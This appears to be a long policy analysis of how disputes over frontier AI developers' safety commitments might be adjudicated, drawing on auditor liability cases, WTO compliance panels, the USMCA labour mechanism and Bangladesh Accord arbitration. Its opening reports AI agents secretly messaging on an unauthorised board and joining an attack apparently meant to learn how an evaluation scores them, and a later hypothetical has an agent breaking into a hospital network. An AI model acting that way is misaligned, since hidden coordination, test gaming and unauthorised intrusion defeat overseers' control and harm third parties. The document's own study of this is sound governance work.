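METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. California can use these findings against OpenAI's alleged assurances of strict control and constant oversight, because a company that was watching constantly would be unlikely to miss so many messages.

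METR also concluded that the agents' attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation would score them. OpenAI can use that finding to argue that one badly designed test caused the attack, and that the remedy should be better tests rather than a broad injunction. It can also cite its cooperation with outsiders as a sign of good faith. The state would answer that agents that will break into another company are dangerous whatever their aim.

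If either side quoted only the helpful parts of the report, California's rules of evidence would generally let the other introduce the rest of it on the same subject. The report is also hearsay if a party offers it to prove what happened, so the investigators might have to testify. California could try to avoid this by arguing that OpenAI had accepted the findings as its own.

### When the auditor is liable

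Illinois's penalties apply to developers, so anyone who wants compensation from a careless auditor has to sue under general law. The usual claim is negligent misrepresentation, which covers a false statement that the speaker had no reasonable grounds to believe and that someone else justifiably relied on.

The main obstacle is showing that the auditor owed a duty to the person who relied on its report. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), investors had invested in Osborne Computer after the accounting firm Arthur Young approved its accounts, and the company soon went bankrupt. The California Supreme Court held that an auditor is generally liable for ordinary negligence only to its client, but can be liable for negligent misrepresentation to a limited group of outsiders if it knew they would rely on the report in a particular type of transaction. An AI auditor could therefore owe a duty to six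 investors if it wrote a report for them to use in considering a share purchase, but probably not to everyone who reads its report on a public website.

Courts may be more generous to people with physical injuries. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped on a vinyl floor in new shoes that carried the *Good Housekeeping* seal. A California appeals court let her sue the magazine's publisher for negligent misrepresentation because it had endorsed the shoes for its own profit and encouraged shoppers to trust the seal. A certifier whose seal appears on a chatbot for children would be in a similar position if it had barely examined the product.

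The EU's Court of Justice considered how much a certifier must do in *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017). Schmitt had received breast implants made by PIP, a French manufacturer that secretly filled them with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had approved PIP's quality system and made several announced visits to the factory. Schmitt argued that surprise inspections or a look at PIP's purchase records would have exposed the fraud.

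The Court held that certifiers had no general duty under EU medical device law to make surprise visits, test the implants or examine business records. But a certifier that has evidence that a product may not meet the requirements must take all the steps necessary to find out whether it does. The Court left it to national law to decide when a certifier must pay damages. Schmitt lost her case in Germany later that year. In 2021, however, an appeals court in Paris found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by other women.

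The EU has no equivalent certifiers for general-purpose AI models, so the ruling is only an analogy. If courts followed it, an auditor could normally rely on a developer's records, but would have to act before its next annual visit if it learned from the news that the developer's AI agents had broken into another company.

Certifiers can also be liable for misleading people about their own work. TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors, and it claimed to recheck each site every year. The FTC alleged that it had skipped the annual check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. It also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients keep describing it as a nonprofit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe settled in 2014 for $200,000. Because the seal meant that somebody had checked the site, the FTC did not have to show that any of the websites had misused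 personal data.

Edelman (2011) found in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* that sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. He argued that an easily obtained seal is most valuable to companies that customers would otherwise distrust.

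## How trade panels and similar bodies rule on compliance

An auditor can report that a company has broken a rule, but usually has no power to settle a dispute over that finding. Some international agreements assign such disputes to a compliance panel, a small body of adjudicators that decides whether a party has done what an agreement or an earlier ruling requires. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has used these panels since 1995. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada has panels that can examine a single mine or call centre. In Bangladesh's clothing industry, foreign brands agreed that unions could take them to binding arbitration over unsafe factories.

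### From complaint to retaliation at the WTO

Only governments can bring a case at the WTO, so a company that objects to a foreign rule has to persuade its own government to complain. The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* sets out the procedure:

1. The complaining government asks for confidential consultations, which normally last up to 60 days.
2. If they fail, it can demand a panel, usually of three people. Citizens of the countries in dispute cannot serve unless both sides agree.
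3. The panel hears both governments, consults experts if it wants to and shows the parties a draft. It should finish within six months.
4. The members adopt the report within 60 days, unless one of the parties appeals or the members agree by consensus to reject it.
5. The losing country gets a reasonable period to change its rule, with 15 months as a guideline for the maximum.
6. If the two sides disagree about whether the change is good enough, a compliance panel decides under Article 21.5, within 90 days and with the original panellists if possible.
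7. If the loser still has not complied, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's exports.

Adoption is nearly automatic because only a consensus can block a report, and the winning country will object to rejecting a ruling in its favor. Before 1995, adoption itself required a consensus, so the losing country could block a report by itself.

A panel cannot add to the obligations in the agreements. It recommends that the losing country bring its rule into line and may suggest how, but the country chooses the method. The winning country normally gets no compensation for harm suffered during the case. Any retaliation must be equivalent to the harm rather than punitive, and it must end once the losing country complies.

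Vidigal studied how governments use these remedies and found that complainants seldom retaliate even when they have permission. They mostly use the threat of retaliation to get the rule changed or to reach a settlement. Retaliation also hurts the country that imposes it, because its consumers pay the higher tariffs. Taylor is more pessimistic, concluding that losing countries have exploited gaps in the rules to delay compliance for long periods, and sometimes permanently.

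One of those gaps is a timing error. The members are supposed to authorise retaliation within 30 days of the end of the reasonable period, but a compliance panel has 90 days to decide whether the losing government has complied. The Congressional Research Service's *Dispute Settlement in the World Trade Organization (WTO)* describes how governments have avoided this conflict by making side agreements about which procedure goes first.

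### Ten years over a tuna label

In the eastern tropical Pacific, large tuna often swim beneath dolphins. Mexican boats find the tuna by chasing the dolphins, surround both with a net and release the dolphins. American law prohibited labeling tuna caught this way "dolphin-safe", and the big American canners and supermarkets would not buy tuna without the label.

Mexico requested consultations in *US–Tuna II (Mexico)* on 24 October 2008. It alleged that the American rules kept the label off Mexican tuna, according to *Measures Concerning the Importation, Marketing and Sale of Tuna and Tuna Products* by the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which handles trade disputes for the American government. Mexico argued that its boats met a stricter test than most because independent observers on board checked whether any dolphin had died.

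The United States answered that the label was voluntary, since anyone could sell tuna without it. The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panels, rejected this in May 2012 because the United States had set a single legal definition of "dolphin-safe" and banned every competing claim about dolphins. The rule was therefore mandatory for anyone who wanted to address the subject at all. One of the three original panellists had disagreed that the rule was mandatory, and the point is still debatable.

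The Appellate Body accepted that the United States could refuse the label to tuna caught by chasing dolphins. It ruled against the United States because the rules were not even-handed. Other fishing methods also kill dolphins, but boats using them in other oceans could get the label without anyone certifying that no dolphin had died.

The next six years were about compliance:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
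| July 2013 | The United States amends the rule, so that captains in every ocean must certify that no dolphin was killed or seriously injured |
| April 2015 | A compliance panel rules mostly against the amended rule |
| November 2015 | The Appellate Body criticises the panel's reasoning but also finds that the rule still discriminates |
| March 2016 | Mexico asks to retaliate by $472.3 million a year, and the United States amends the rule again |
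| April 2017 | An arbitrator sets the limit at $163.23 million a year |
| October 2017 | Two compliance panels with the same members find that the 2016 rule complies |
| December 2018 | The Appellate Body upholds that finding, and the members adopt it on 11 January 2019 |

*US measures on Mexican tuna held WTO-illegal* (Raja, 2015) reports on the April 2015 ruling, by which time much of the argument was about verification. Large boats in Mexico's fishing grounds needed an independent observer to certify the catch, while in most other places the captain's own statement was enough. Captains had a reason to report that no dolphins had died, because they wanted to sell their fish.

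The 2016 rule for the dolphin-safe label set conditions on how boats caught the tuna, who certified the catch, and how canners kept certified fish apart from the rest (Alcover, 2020, *United States*). The United States did not put an observer on every boat, but it required training for captains and stricter records, and it could demand observers in fisheries where the danger to dolphins was high. The compliance panels accepted that a country may check less strictly where the risk is lower, as long as the difference in checking matches the difference in risk.

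The timing of the retaliation figure shows how poorly the procedures are coordinated. The arbitrators estimated what the 2013 rule cost Mexico's exporters each year, but the United States had replaced that rule a year before they announced the figure. Six months after the announcement, the compliance panels approved the new rule, which removed the grounds for retaliating.

Mexico's ten-year case forced the United States to tighten the checks on everyone else's tuna, but Mexico never won the label for tuna caught by its own method, which was why it had sued.

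### Whose standards count as international?

Mexico also argued that the definition of "dolphin-safe" under the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program, which both countries had joined, was a relevant international standard. Under that definition, tuna qualified if no dolphin died or was seriously injured, even if the boat had chased dolphins to find it. WTO rules require governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. A regulation that follows such a standard is rebuttably presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

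The first panel agreed that this was an international standard, but thought it too weak to achieve what the United States wanted. The Appellate Body held that it was not an international standard, because the body that writes such a standard must be open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. A country could join the dolphin programme only if the existing parties agreed by consensus to invite it.

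A technically excellent and widely followed standard can therefore still fail the test because of who was allowed to join the group that wrote it. ISO would have little trouble passing, since national standards bodies from around the world can join. A standard from a group of AI developers that chose its own members probably would not qualify.

### Appeals that nobody can hear

The Appellate Body should have seven judges, three of whom hear each case, and the WTO's member governments appoint them by consensus. The United States had complained for years that the judges took too long, created obligations that governments had never accepted and treated their own past decisions as binding. It began blocking new appointments, and in December 2019 the number of judges fell below the three needed to hear a case. The last judge's term ended in November 2020.

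A losing country can now block the adoption of a panel's report by appealing it. The members cannot adopt a report while an appeal is pending, and the appeals body has no judges, so the appeal stays pending indefinitely. Indonesia did this in December 2022, days after a panel ruled for the EU in a dispute over Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore. The United States did it the following month with several rulings against its steel and aluminium tariffs. A country can block a compliance panel's report in the same way.

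The EU, China, Canada, Mexico and others have agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitration instead, under a clause that lets members arbitrate by mutual consent. The United States has not joined, so if a case like the tuna dispute began today, either side could stop it after the first report.

### A panel for a single workplace

Ordinary trade panels judge governments, so they are poorly suited to dealing with one badly run factory. In 2008, American and Guatemalan unions complained that Guatemala was not enforcing its labour laws. According to Brookings' *Assessing the USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism in Mexico*, the panel decided nine years later, in 2017, that Guatemala's failure to enforce the laws had not affected trade in the way the agreement required for a breach, and nobody could appeal.

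The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since July 2020, has a quicker procedure called the Rapid Response Labor Mechanism. It covers only the denial of workers' rights to form unions and bargain collectively, one workplace at a time. The workplace must be in manufacturing, services or mining, and its goods or services must either be traded across the border or compete with ones that are. The annex, published by Global Affairs Canada, sets short deadlines.

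If a union in Mexico petitions the US government and the government finds the complaint credible, it asks Mexico to investigate. Mexico has ten days to say whether it will, and 45 days from the request to report. From the day of the request, the United States can delay the final settlement of customs accounts for goods from the workplace named in the complaint, which puts some pressure on the company before anyone has ruled against it.

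If the two governments cannot agree, the United States can ask for a panel. The agreement's secretariat draws three panelists by lot within three business days, one from each country's list and one from a joint list of people from neither country. The panel asks Mexico to let it inspect the workplace. Mexico can refuse, but the panel must take the refusal into account. If Mexico agrees, the panel should inspect within 30 days and rule within another 30. It also gives its view of how serious the violation was and, if it can, identifies the people responsible.

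Penalties apply to the company's goods or services, even though the company is not a party to the case. For a first violation, the United States can withdraw the low tariff on goods from that workplace or impose penalties on them. If the owner has one earlier ruling against it, the penalties can extend to similar goods from its other sites. After two earlier rulings, the United States can refuse the goods entry. It must lift any penalty as soon as the governments agree, or a panel finds, that the company has fixed the violation. If a panel finds that it has not, Mexico must wait 180 days before asking a panel again.

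The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Advancing worker-centred trade in the 2026 CUSMA review* points out that the mechanism applies in practice only to Mexico, because a claim about an American workplace must involve an enforced order of the US labour board. Running the mechanism has also taken considerable money and staff from both governments, according to Bown and Claussen.

### San Martín and the later panels

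The United States lost the first case to reach a panel. Los Mineros, a miners' union, had gone on strike in 2007 at Grupo México's San Martín mine in Zacatecas. The company later reopened the mine with other workers while the strike was still legally in force. In 2023 the United States alleged that this denied the strikers their rights. Mexico disagreed, and in August the United States requested a panel.

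The panel first found that the mine was the kind of workplace the mechanism covers. Kagan (2024), in *Mexico prevails in first USMCA RRM panel decision*, notes that the proof came from a filing by the mine's owner. But in its April 2024 decision the panel held that it could not apply the mechanism to this dispute, essentially because the dispute had begun long before the agreement and belonged under Mexico's older labour law. The United States therefore lost, but the panel did not find that Grupo México had treated the strikers properly.

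In USTR's *USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism Panel Releases Determination Regarding Grupo México Mine* (2024), Katherine Tai, then the US Trade Representative, said that the ruling effectively let the company go on violating the miners' rights. She also said that the mechanism had already benefited almost 30,000 workers and produced over $5 million in back pay and benefits. No panel had yet ruled for the United States. The figures are the US government's own, but they suggest that the threat of a panel produced most of these gains.

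The United States won the next two panel cases it announced. Managers at an Atento call centre in Hidalgo had dismissed union organisers and pressed workers to support a rival union. Mexico agreed that this had denied the workers their rights but thought Atento had fixed the problem. The panel had to judge whether the remedy was enough, much as a WTO compliance panel would. It found that Mexico's measures "did not change the labor climate", according to USTR's *USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism Panel Finds Denial of Rights by Atento* (2025).

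The other case concerned Camino Rojo, a gold and silver mine owned by the Canadian company Orla Mining. USTR's *USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism Panel Finds “Severe” Denial of Rights* (2026) reports that the panel found the mine had favoured one union over another amid threats and violence, in an area with organised crime. The panel held that the company had a greater responsibility to protect workers because it knew about the criminals. It proposed nine kinds of remedy, including a public apology, reinstatement of workers and extra security.

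Neither case moved quickly. Under the annex's deadlines, a panel that inspects a workplace should rule about ten or eleven weeks after the request, but Atento's workers waited 16 months for a published ruling. At Camino Rojo, the panel did not visit the mine until a year after the United States' request, and a panel that arrives so late has to rely heavily on what witnesses remember.

### Binding arbitration for factory safety

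In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them making clothes for foreign brands. TÜV Rheinland, the certifier in the breast-implant cases, had audited one of the building's factories the year before. It later said the audit covered working conditions, not the building's structure.

Within weeks, brands and unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Governments supported it, but it was a contract between private organisations. Independent engineers inspected each factory for fire, electrical and structural dangers, published their reports and set deadlines for repairs. The brands did not own the factories, so they promised to require their suppliers to make the repairs, to agree prices that let suppliers afford them, and eventually to stop buying from any supplier that refused.

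If a union thought a brand had broken these promises, it first took the complaint to a steering committee in which the brands and the unions had three votes each and the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, provided the chair. The committee had 21 days to decide by majority vote, and either side could then appeal to binding arbitration.

Two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, brought complaints against two brands. According to IndustriALL, the cases were about whether the brands had made their suppliers meet the repair deadlines and had agreed terms that let the suppliers pay for the work. The committee deadlocked. All three brand representatives rejected one of the complaints, and all three union representatives supported it. The unions began arbitration in July and October 2016, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague administered both cases.

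The three arbitrators, in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017), rejected the brands' objection that a deadlock was not a decision and so could not be appealed. If the objection had succeeded, either side could have prevented any arbitration by voting together. The arbitrators noted that the committee had investigated both complaints and sent out its conclusions in writing, and that the Accord did not require any particular form of decision.

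The brands also complained that the arbitration clause had "significant deficiencies", but agreed to arbitrate these two disputes under a standard set of UN rules. The unions were lucky, because a brand that wanted to avoid arbitration might have spent years arguing about how to appoint the arbitrators and where they should sit. When the signatories replaced the Accord in 2018, they specified The Hague and the Permanent Court of Arbitration in the new text.

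The arbitrators never decided whether either brand had broken its promises. The brands settled in December 2017 and January 2018, two months before the first full hearing was due, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018). IndustriALL reports that the brand in the second settlement agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, and $300,000 to a fund to support workers. The repair money comes to at most about $13,000 a factory, which would cover little of the work of strengthening a concrete building. *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases closed* (The Independent, Bangladesh, 2018) reported that both brands had met all the settlement terms by July 2018.

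The arbitrators refused to keep the proceedings completely secret, because the Accord protected over 2 million workers in more than 1,600 factories. But they kept the names of the two brands confidential, partly because the Accord promised not to link particular companies with particular factories. Shoppers therefore could not punish the brands, and workers could not find out whether they had been making the brands' clothes.

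The inspections probably achieved more than the arbitration. By the Accord's own count, factories had fixed about 85% of the original problems by the spring of 2018. Several large American retailers, including Walmart and Gap, never joined and set up their own scheme with weaker legal commitments. The Accord also met resistance in Bangladesh, and after a long court case there, it handed its work in the country to a new council in 2020. Factory owners have seats on the council alongside the brands and unions.

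### The three systems compared

| | WTO | Rapid Response Labor Mechanism | Bangladesh Accord (2013) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | Member governments | The American or Mexican government, often after a union's petition; Canada and Mexico have a parallel procedure | Any brand or union that signed |
| What text the panel interprets | Trade agreements between governments | Labour laws that a country needs to meet its obligations under the USMCA | A contract between brands and unions |
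| Who finds the facts | The panel, from the governments' evidence and any experts it consults | The accused government first, then the panel, which can inspect the workplace with that government's consent | Independent engineers inspect factories; the steering committee and then the arbitrators examine what the brand did |
| What follows a breach | Time to comply, then retaliation equivalent to the harm | Loss of low tariffs, penalties on goods or services, and a ban on goods after repeated violations | An arbitration award that national courts can enforce |
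| How it has failed | Long delays, and since 2019 a loser can block a ruling by appealing | Missed deadlines, and a first case that fell outside its scope | Secret settlements with no ruling on the merits, and companies that refused to join |

The systems also differ in what happens when somebody refuses to appoint a judge. At the WTO, one government's refusal stopped appeals for everyone. Under the labour mechanism, the governments can request panels even if one of them never names anyone to its list, and the secretariat picks the panellists by lot, so neither side can hold up a case by objecting to a name. In the Bangladesh cases, the brands and unions agreed that the head of the Permanent Court of Arbitration could make any appointment they couldn't agree on.

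## Whether a panel could rule on frontier AI obligations

Frontier AI has no equivalent of the WTO's compliance panels or the Bangladesh arbitrators. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking its own safety framework, each side published its reading of the disputed line. Nobody was responsible for deciding which reading was correct unless the Attorney General sued.

### What a panel would need

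A panel that could settle such a dispute would need:

1. a text precise enough to apply, because nobody can rule consistently on a promise of "appropriate" safeguards
2. consent from the parties, unless a state gives the panel its power
3. a complainant with the right to bring a case and a reason to do so
4. access to confidential models, logs and staff
5. members or advisers who can tell a failed safeguard from a badly designed test
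6. a procedure that ends before newer models have replaced the one in dispute
7. a penalty that costs the loser more than compliance would have

The time limit is one of the hardest conditions to meet. Atento's workers waited 16 months for a ruling on one call centre, while OpenAI went from its first launch at the High level in cybersecurity to its first model at the Critical level in about seven months.

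British construction law has had a quicker method since 1998. Either side in most building contracts can take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally has 28 days to decide. The loser must comply at once but can reargue the whole case later in court or arbitration. An AI panel could likewise decide within a month whether a developer must restore a safeguard, and leave the final decision for later. However, a mistaken order might hold back a harmless model while competitors release theirs.

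### Bodies that exist now

The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, meets more of these conditions than any other existing body. It can demand documents, test a model and impose a large fine, and it needs no consent from a company that sells in the EU. Article 89 of the AI Act also lets companies that build products on someone else's model complain about a breach. But the Commission decides whether to pursue the complaint, and it then investigates, rules and sets the fine itself. Independent judges review the decision only if someone challenges it, and their review can take years. The Commission also enforces the act rather than developers' promises, so it may have no reason to rule on a commitment that goes further than the act.

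An American court is independent from the start and can order a developer to hand over its records, but it is slow. Musk got a verdict more than two years after he first sued OpenAI, and it decided only whether he had sued in time. Judges can appoint a neutral technical expert but rarely do, so they usually have to choose between experts paid by the parties. New York's new office could build its own expertise, but the Attorney General would still have to sue for penalties.

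The White House accord has a text and willing signatories but no way to bring a complaint. The companies promised controls to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. A panel could apply that promise to an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Each company also promised an internal team to check its controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive their reports. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Because the accord is voluntary, whoever oversees it for the White House cannot use it to give a company orders. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set standards, which could eventually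 give a panel a more detailed text to apply.

The United States and China have agreed even less. After their leaders met in September 2026, they announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, according to the official statements reproduced in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. None of this commits either country to a result that a panel could check.

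The planned US-China incident channel might create an obligation that a panel could rule on. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to require its own large AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The two sides could then agree on how serious an incident must be before one has to warn the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the governments adopted a threshold like that, a panel could decide whether one of them had failed to report an attack. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, was more doubtful and said that September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

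The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. States that join meet in a Conference of the Parties, which can help them reach a "friendly settlement" of a dispute but cannot impose one. The convention sets broad duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law rather than requiring particular tests. Each state chooses whether to apply these duties directly to private companies or deal with those companies in another way. The convention does not cover national defence. A government could use the conference to criticise another for neglecting a dangerous developer, but not to obtain a ruling against the developer.

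### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To be certified, a country would have to adopt the organisation's standards in its own law and show that it could enforce them. For example, it might have to license any model trained with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, the firms that train such models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

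Member countries would penalize uncertified places by refusing to import products containing AI from them, and could also refuse to export chips to them. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring countries to impose these trade restrictions as a condition of their own certification. Governments often avoid punishing each other because it is costly and they hope someone else will do it, but under this rule a country that did nothing would risk losing its certificate.

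The model comes from aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines if the country does not meet international safety standards. Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded the International Civil Aviation Organization, to 23 in 2019, despite a many-thousandfold increase in passengers. Better engines and navigation explain some of that improvement. Trager and colleagues also report that countries' compliance with the international recommendations on money laundering rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but acknowledge that the effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure.

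Under certification, each country's own regulator inspects its companies, so foreigners do not need access to a laboratory. But certification cannot settle a dispute about one developer's promise. If a single American laboratory skipped a required test, the organisation could either leave the country's certificate in place or withdraw it, and withdrawing it would punish every other AI company in the country. An independent panel would be most useful for hearing a country's objection to losing its certificate, because so much trade would depend on the decision.

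### Draft treaties

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a full draft treaty with a dispute clause. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human abilities. Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in SB 53, and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. A panel could rule on these numerical limits much more easily than on a safety framework.

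A country that suspects another of cheating notifies that country and the treaty's Executive Council. The accused country must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If this doesn't settle the matter, the complainant can ask the council to decide, and the council can call for technical evidence and closed hearings. After finding a violation, it can require more monitoring or the surrender of AI chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". These range from cyber sabotage to military strikes, which the draft treats as a last resort.

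The main weakness is who sits on the council. Its first members would be the United States and China, the two countries most likely to accuse each other. Inspecting a suspected site also requires the council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, instead lets an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its council vote against it. With two members, that rule would let an inspection proceed unless both objected. An independent decision is more important here because a mistaken finding could lead to an air strike instead of a tariff.

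Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. Other recent proposals are less drastic, but most of them concentrate on detecting violations rather than ruling on them:

- Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would build an international agency in stages. It would start by running evaluations of frontier models and end by monitoring compliance with safeguards, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material.
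- *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional treaty under which countries could verify each other's compliance.
- ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wants the US government to define an adequate safety framework, hold every covered developer's framework to that minimum and have independent bodies check compliance.

Researchers put verification first because, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues, states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust rivals to do the same. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the international proposals depend on tools such as chips that measure their own use and cryptographic proof that a training run obeyed the rules, neither of which yet works well enough for governance. Even with better detection, someone would still have to interpret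 the rules, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) leaves enforcement and collective decision-making outside its scope.

Private arbitration is further along. In 2024 JAMS, an American arbitration company, issued rules for disputes about AI systems. They require a party that has to disclose its model to make it available to experts in a secure environment, and the experts may not take any material away. This is a practical way to give experts access to a confidential model, although the party under examination sets up the environment. The rules apply only if both sides have agreed to them, usually in a contract.

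### One clause before three tribunals

An invented dispute shows how much depends on who is deciding. Cedar, a Californian developer, has this sentence in its official safety framework:

"If a model reaches Level 3 in cybersecurity, a person will review every security alert within an hour."

Cedar's tests of a new model are inconclusive. It announces that it will treat the model as Level 3 as a precaution, but for 60 days its staff review the alerts only the next morning. One night, an agent running on the model breaks into a Canadian hospital's network. Cedar says the promise never applied because nobody showed that the model had reached Level 3. The real-world disagreement over GPT-5.3-Codex was also about whether a condition applied.

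California's Attorney General sues under SB 53. To prove that Cedar broke its framework, he must show either that the model reached Level 3 or that "reaches" includes a precautionary classification. If Cedar writes "reaches, or is treated as reaching" elsewhere in the framework, the judge could reasonably conclude that it left out the extra words here on purpose, and rule for the company. If the state won instead, the maximum penalty would be $1 million for a single violation, or $60 million if the judge counted each day as a separate violation.

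A bank takes Cedar to arbitration over the same 60 days. Cedar's engineers use the model on the bank's records, and the bank's contract incorporates the framework. During negotiations, Cedar's sales director wrote in an email that "any model we treat as Level 3 gets live review". Under California law, the arbitrators can use that email to interpret an ambiguous term, so the bank probably wins. The contract sets damages of $20,000 a day, or $1.2 million in total. The earlier judgment does not bind the bank, because it was not a party to that case.

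Canada, meanwhile, brings a case against the United States under an imaginary treaty in which each country promises to enforce its developers' safety frameworks effectively. The panel asks whether the American system of enforcement works, and it can answer without deciding what Cedar's sentence means. One unsuccessful lawsuit is weak evidence that the system doesn't work, so Canada probably loses unless it can show a pattern of neglect.

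| | California court | Arbitrators | Interstate panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is accused | Cedar | Cedar | The United States |
| Evidence that matters most | The wording of the whole framework | The sales director's email | The record of American enforcement |
| Probable winner | Cedar | The bank | The United States |
| Remedy if the complainant wins | Penalty paid to the state | Agreed damages paid to the bank, enforceable in more than 170 countries | A recommendation to improve enforcement, then trade penalties if nothing changes |
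| Who can read the decision | Anyone | Often only the parties | Usually anyone |

All three decisions could be correct. None of them would compensate the hospital, which would have to bring its own negligence claim.

### What a WTO panel could already decide

A WTO panel could rule on a government's decision to require AI certificates, but not on Cedar's promise. Suppose Canada bans the sale of household robots that run on frontier models unless a Canadian laboratory has certified the model. South Korea complains that its manufacturers wait nine months for a test, while Canadian manufacturers wait two.

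The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade would apply because the rule is mandatory and a robot is a product. The panel would ask:

1. Does Canada treat Korean robots less favourably than its own or another country's?
2. Does the rule restrict trade more than necessary, given the danger it addresses?
3. Did Canada base the rule on a relevant international standard, if a suitable one exists?

Canada would probably lose on the waiting times unless it had a good explanation, such as missing documents from the Korean companies. On necessity, South Korea would argue that Canada could accept test results from competent Korean laboratories. Canada could answer that those laboratories use weaker tests, and the panel could ask technical experts whether they do.

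A chatbot used over the internet is harder to classify. It is probably a service, and a separate agreement covers services. Some obligations under that agreement depend on which markets each country has agreed to open. Trager and colleagues assume that trade law applies to AI even without a specific agreement, but they acknowledge that this is debatable.

They are optimistic that import bans on AI from uncertified countries would survive a challenge. A panel testing whether a ban is necessary would weigh the importance of the ban's aim, how much it contributes to that aim and how far it restricts trade, then look for a less restrictive alternative. Protecting people's lives is plainly important, but the ban's contribution would be harder to prove, because the country imposing it would need evidence that certified countries produce safer AI.

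The closest precedent is a WTO dispute over shrimp. The United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the way the United States applied the ban, partly because it required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme. Even shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets were excluded if they came from an uncertified country. The United States then began accepting programmes of comparable effectiveness, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised system. A rule on AI certificates would therefore be legally safer if it accepted different kinds of national regulation that achieved the same result.

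Trager and colleagues also hope that their proposed organisation's standards would count as international standards, which would make rules based on them easier to defend. But they suggest that a small group of countries might start the scheme. Under the Appellate Body's reasoning in the tuna case, a standard would not count as international if it came from a group that other WTO members could join only by invitation.

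A government that expected to lose could say that its rule protected national security. In 2019 a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that it could review such a claim, but the United States maintains that each country decides for itself what its security requires. Even after a clear ruling, the losing government could block the panel's report by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no judges to hear the case.

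### Arguments over a standing panel

Supporters of a standing panel can point to the risk of inconsistent rulings. A California judge, New York's new office and the European Commission could soon interpret the same sentence in a developer's framework differently, and the developer would not know which reading to follow. A panel could give a common answer to narrow questions of fact, such as whether a model had crossed a threshold, and courts could use that answer as evidence. Some differences would remain because, as in Cedar's case, each body would apply a different law.

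Courts already decide technical cases about patents and medicines with the help of expert witnesses, which weakens the argument that a panel is needed for its expertise. A panel's main advantage would be experience, because someone who has examined 30 disputed evaluations will spot a poor one faster than a judge seeing one for the first time. A panel would need years to hear that many cases.

Industry capture is a serious danger, because most people who understand how to train a frontier model have worked for the companies the panel would judge. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. The panel's rules could exclude anyone who owns shares in a developer or recently worked for one, and could require members to be chosen by lot, as the North American labour mechanism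 does. Those exclusions would shrink an already small pool of specialists. It may be better to appoint independent lawyers as panellists and have engineers advise them in front of both parties, so that each side can challenge the advice.

A panel would also have to keep some evidence secret, because details of a safeguard can help someone defeat it and an inspector could carry a developer's methods to a competitor. The IAEA faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when governments began giving it intelligence about other countries' nuclear programmes. Trager and colleagues describe how it restricted the material to a few staff, made them sign nondisclosure agreements and punished leaks. An AI panel could do the same and publish its reasons without the sensitive evidence. The public would then have to trust rulings it could not fully check, though at present it usually has to trust the developer.

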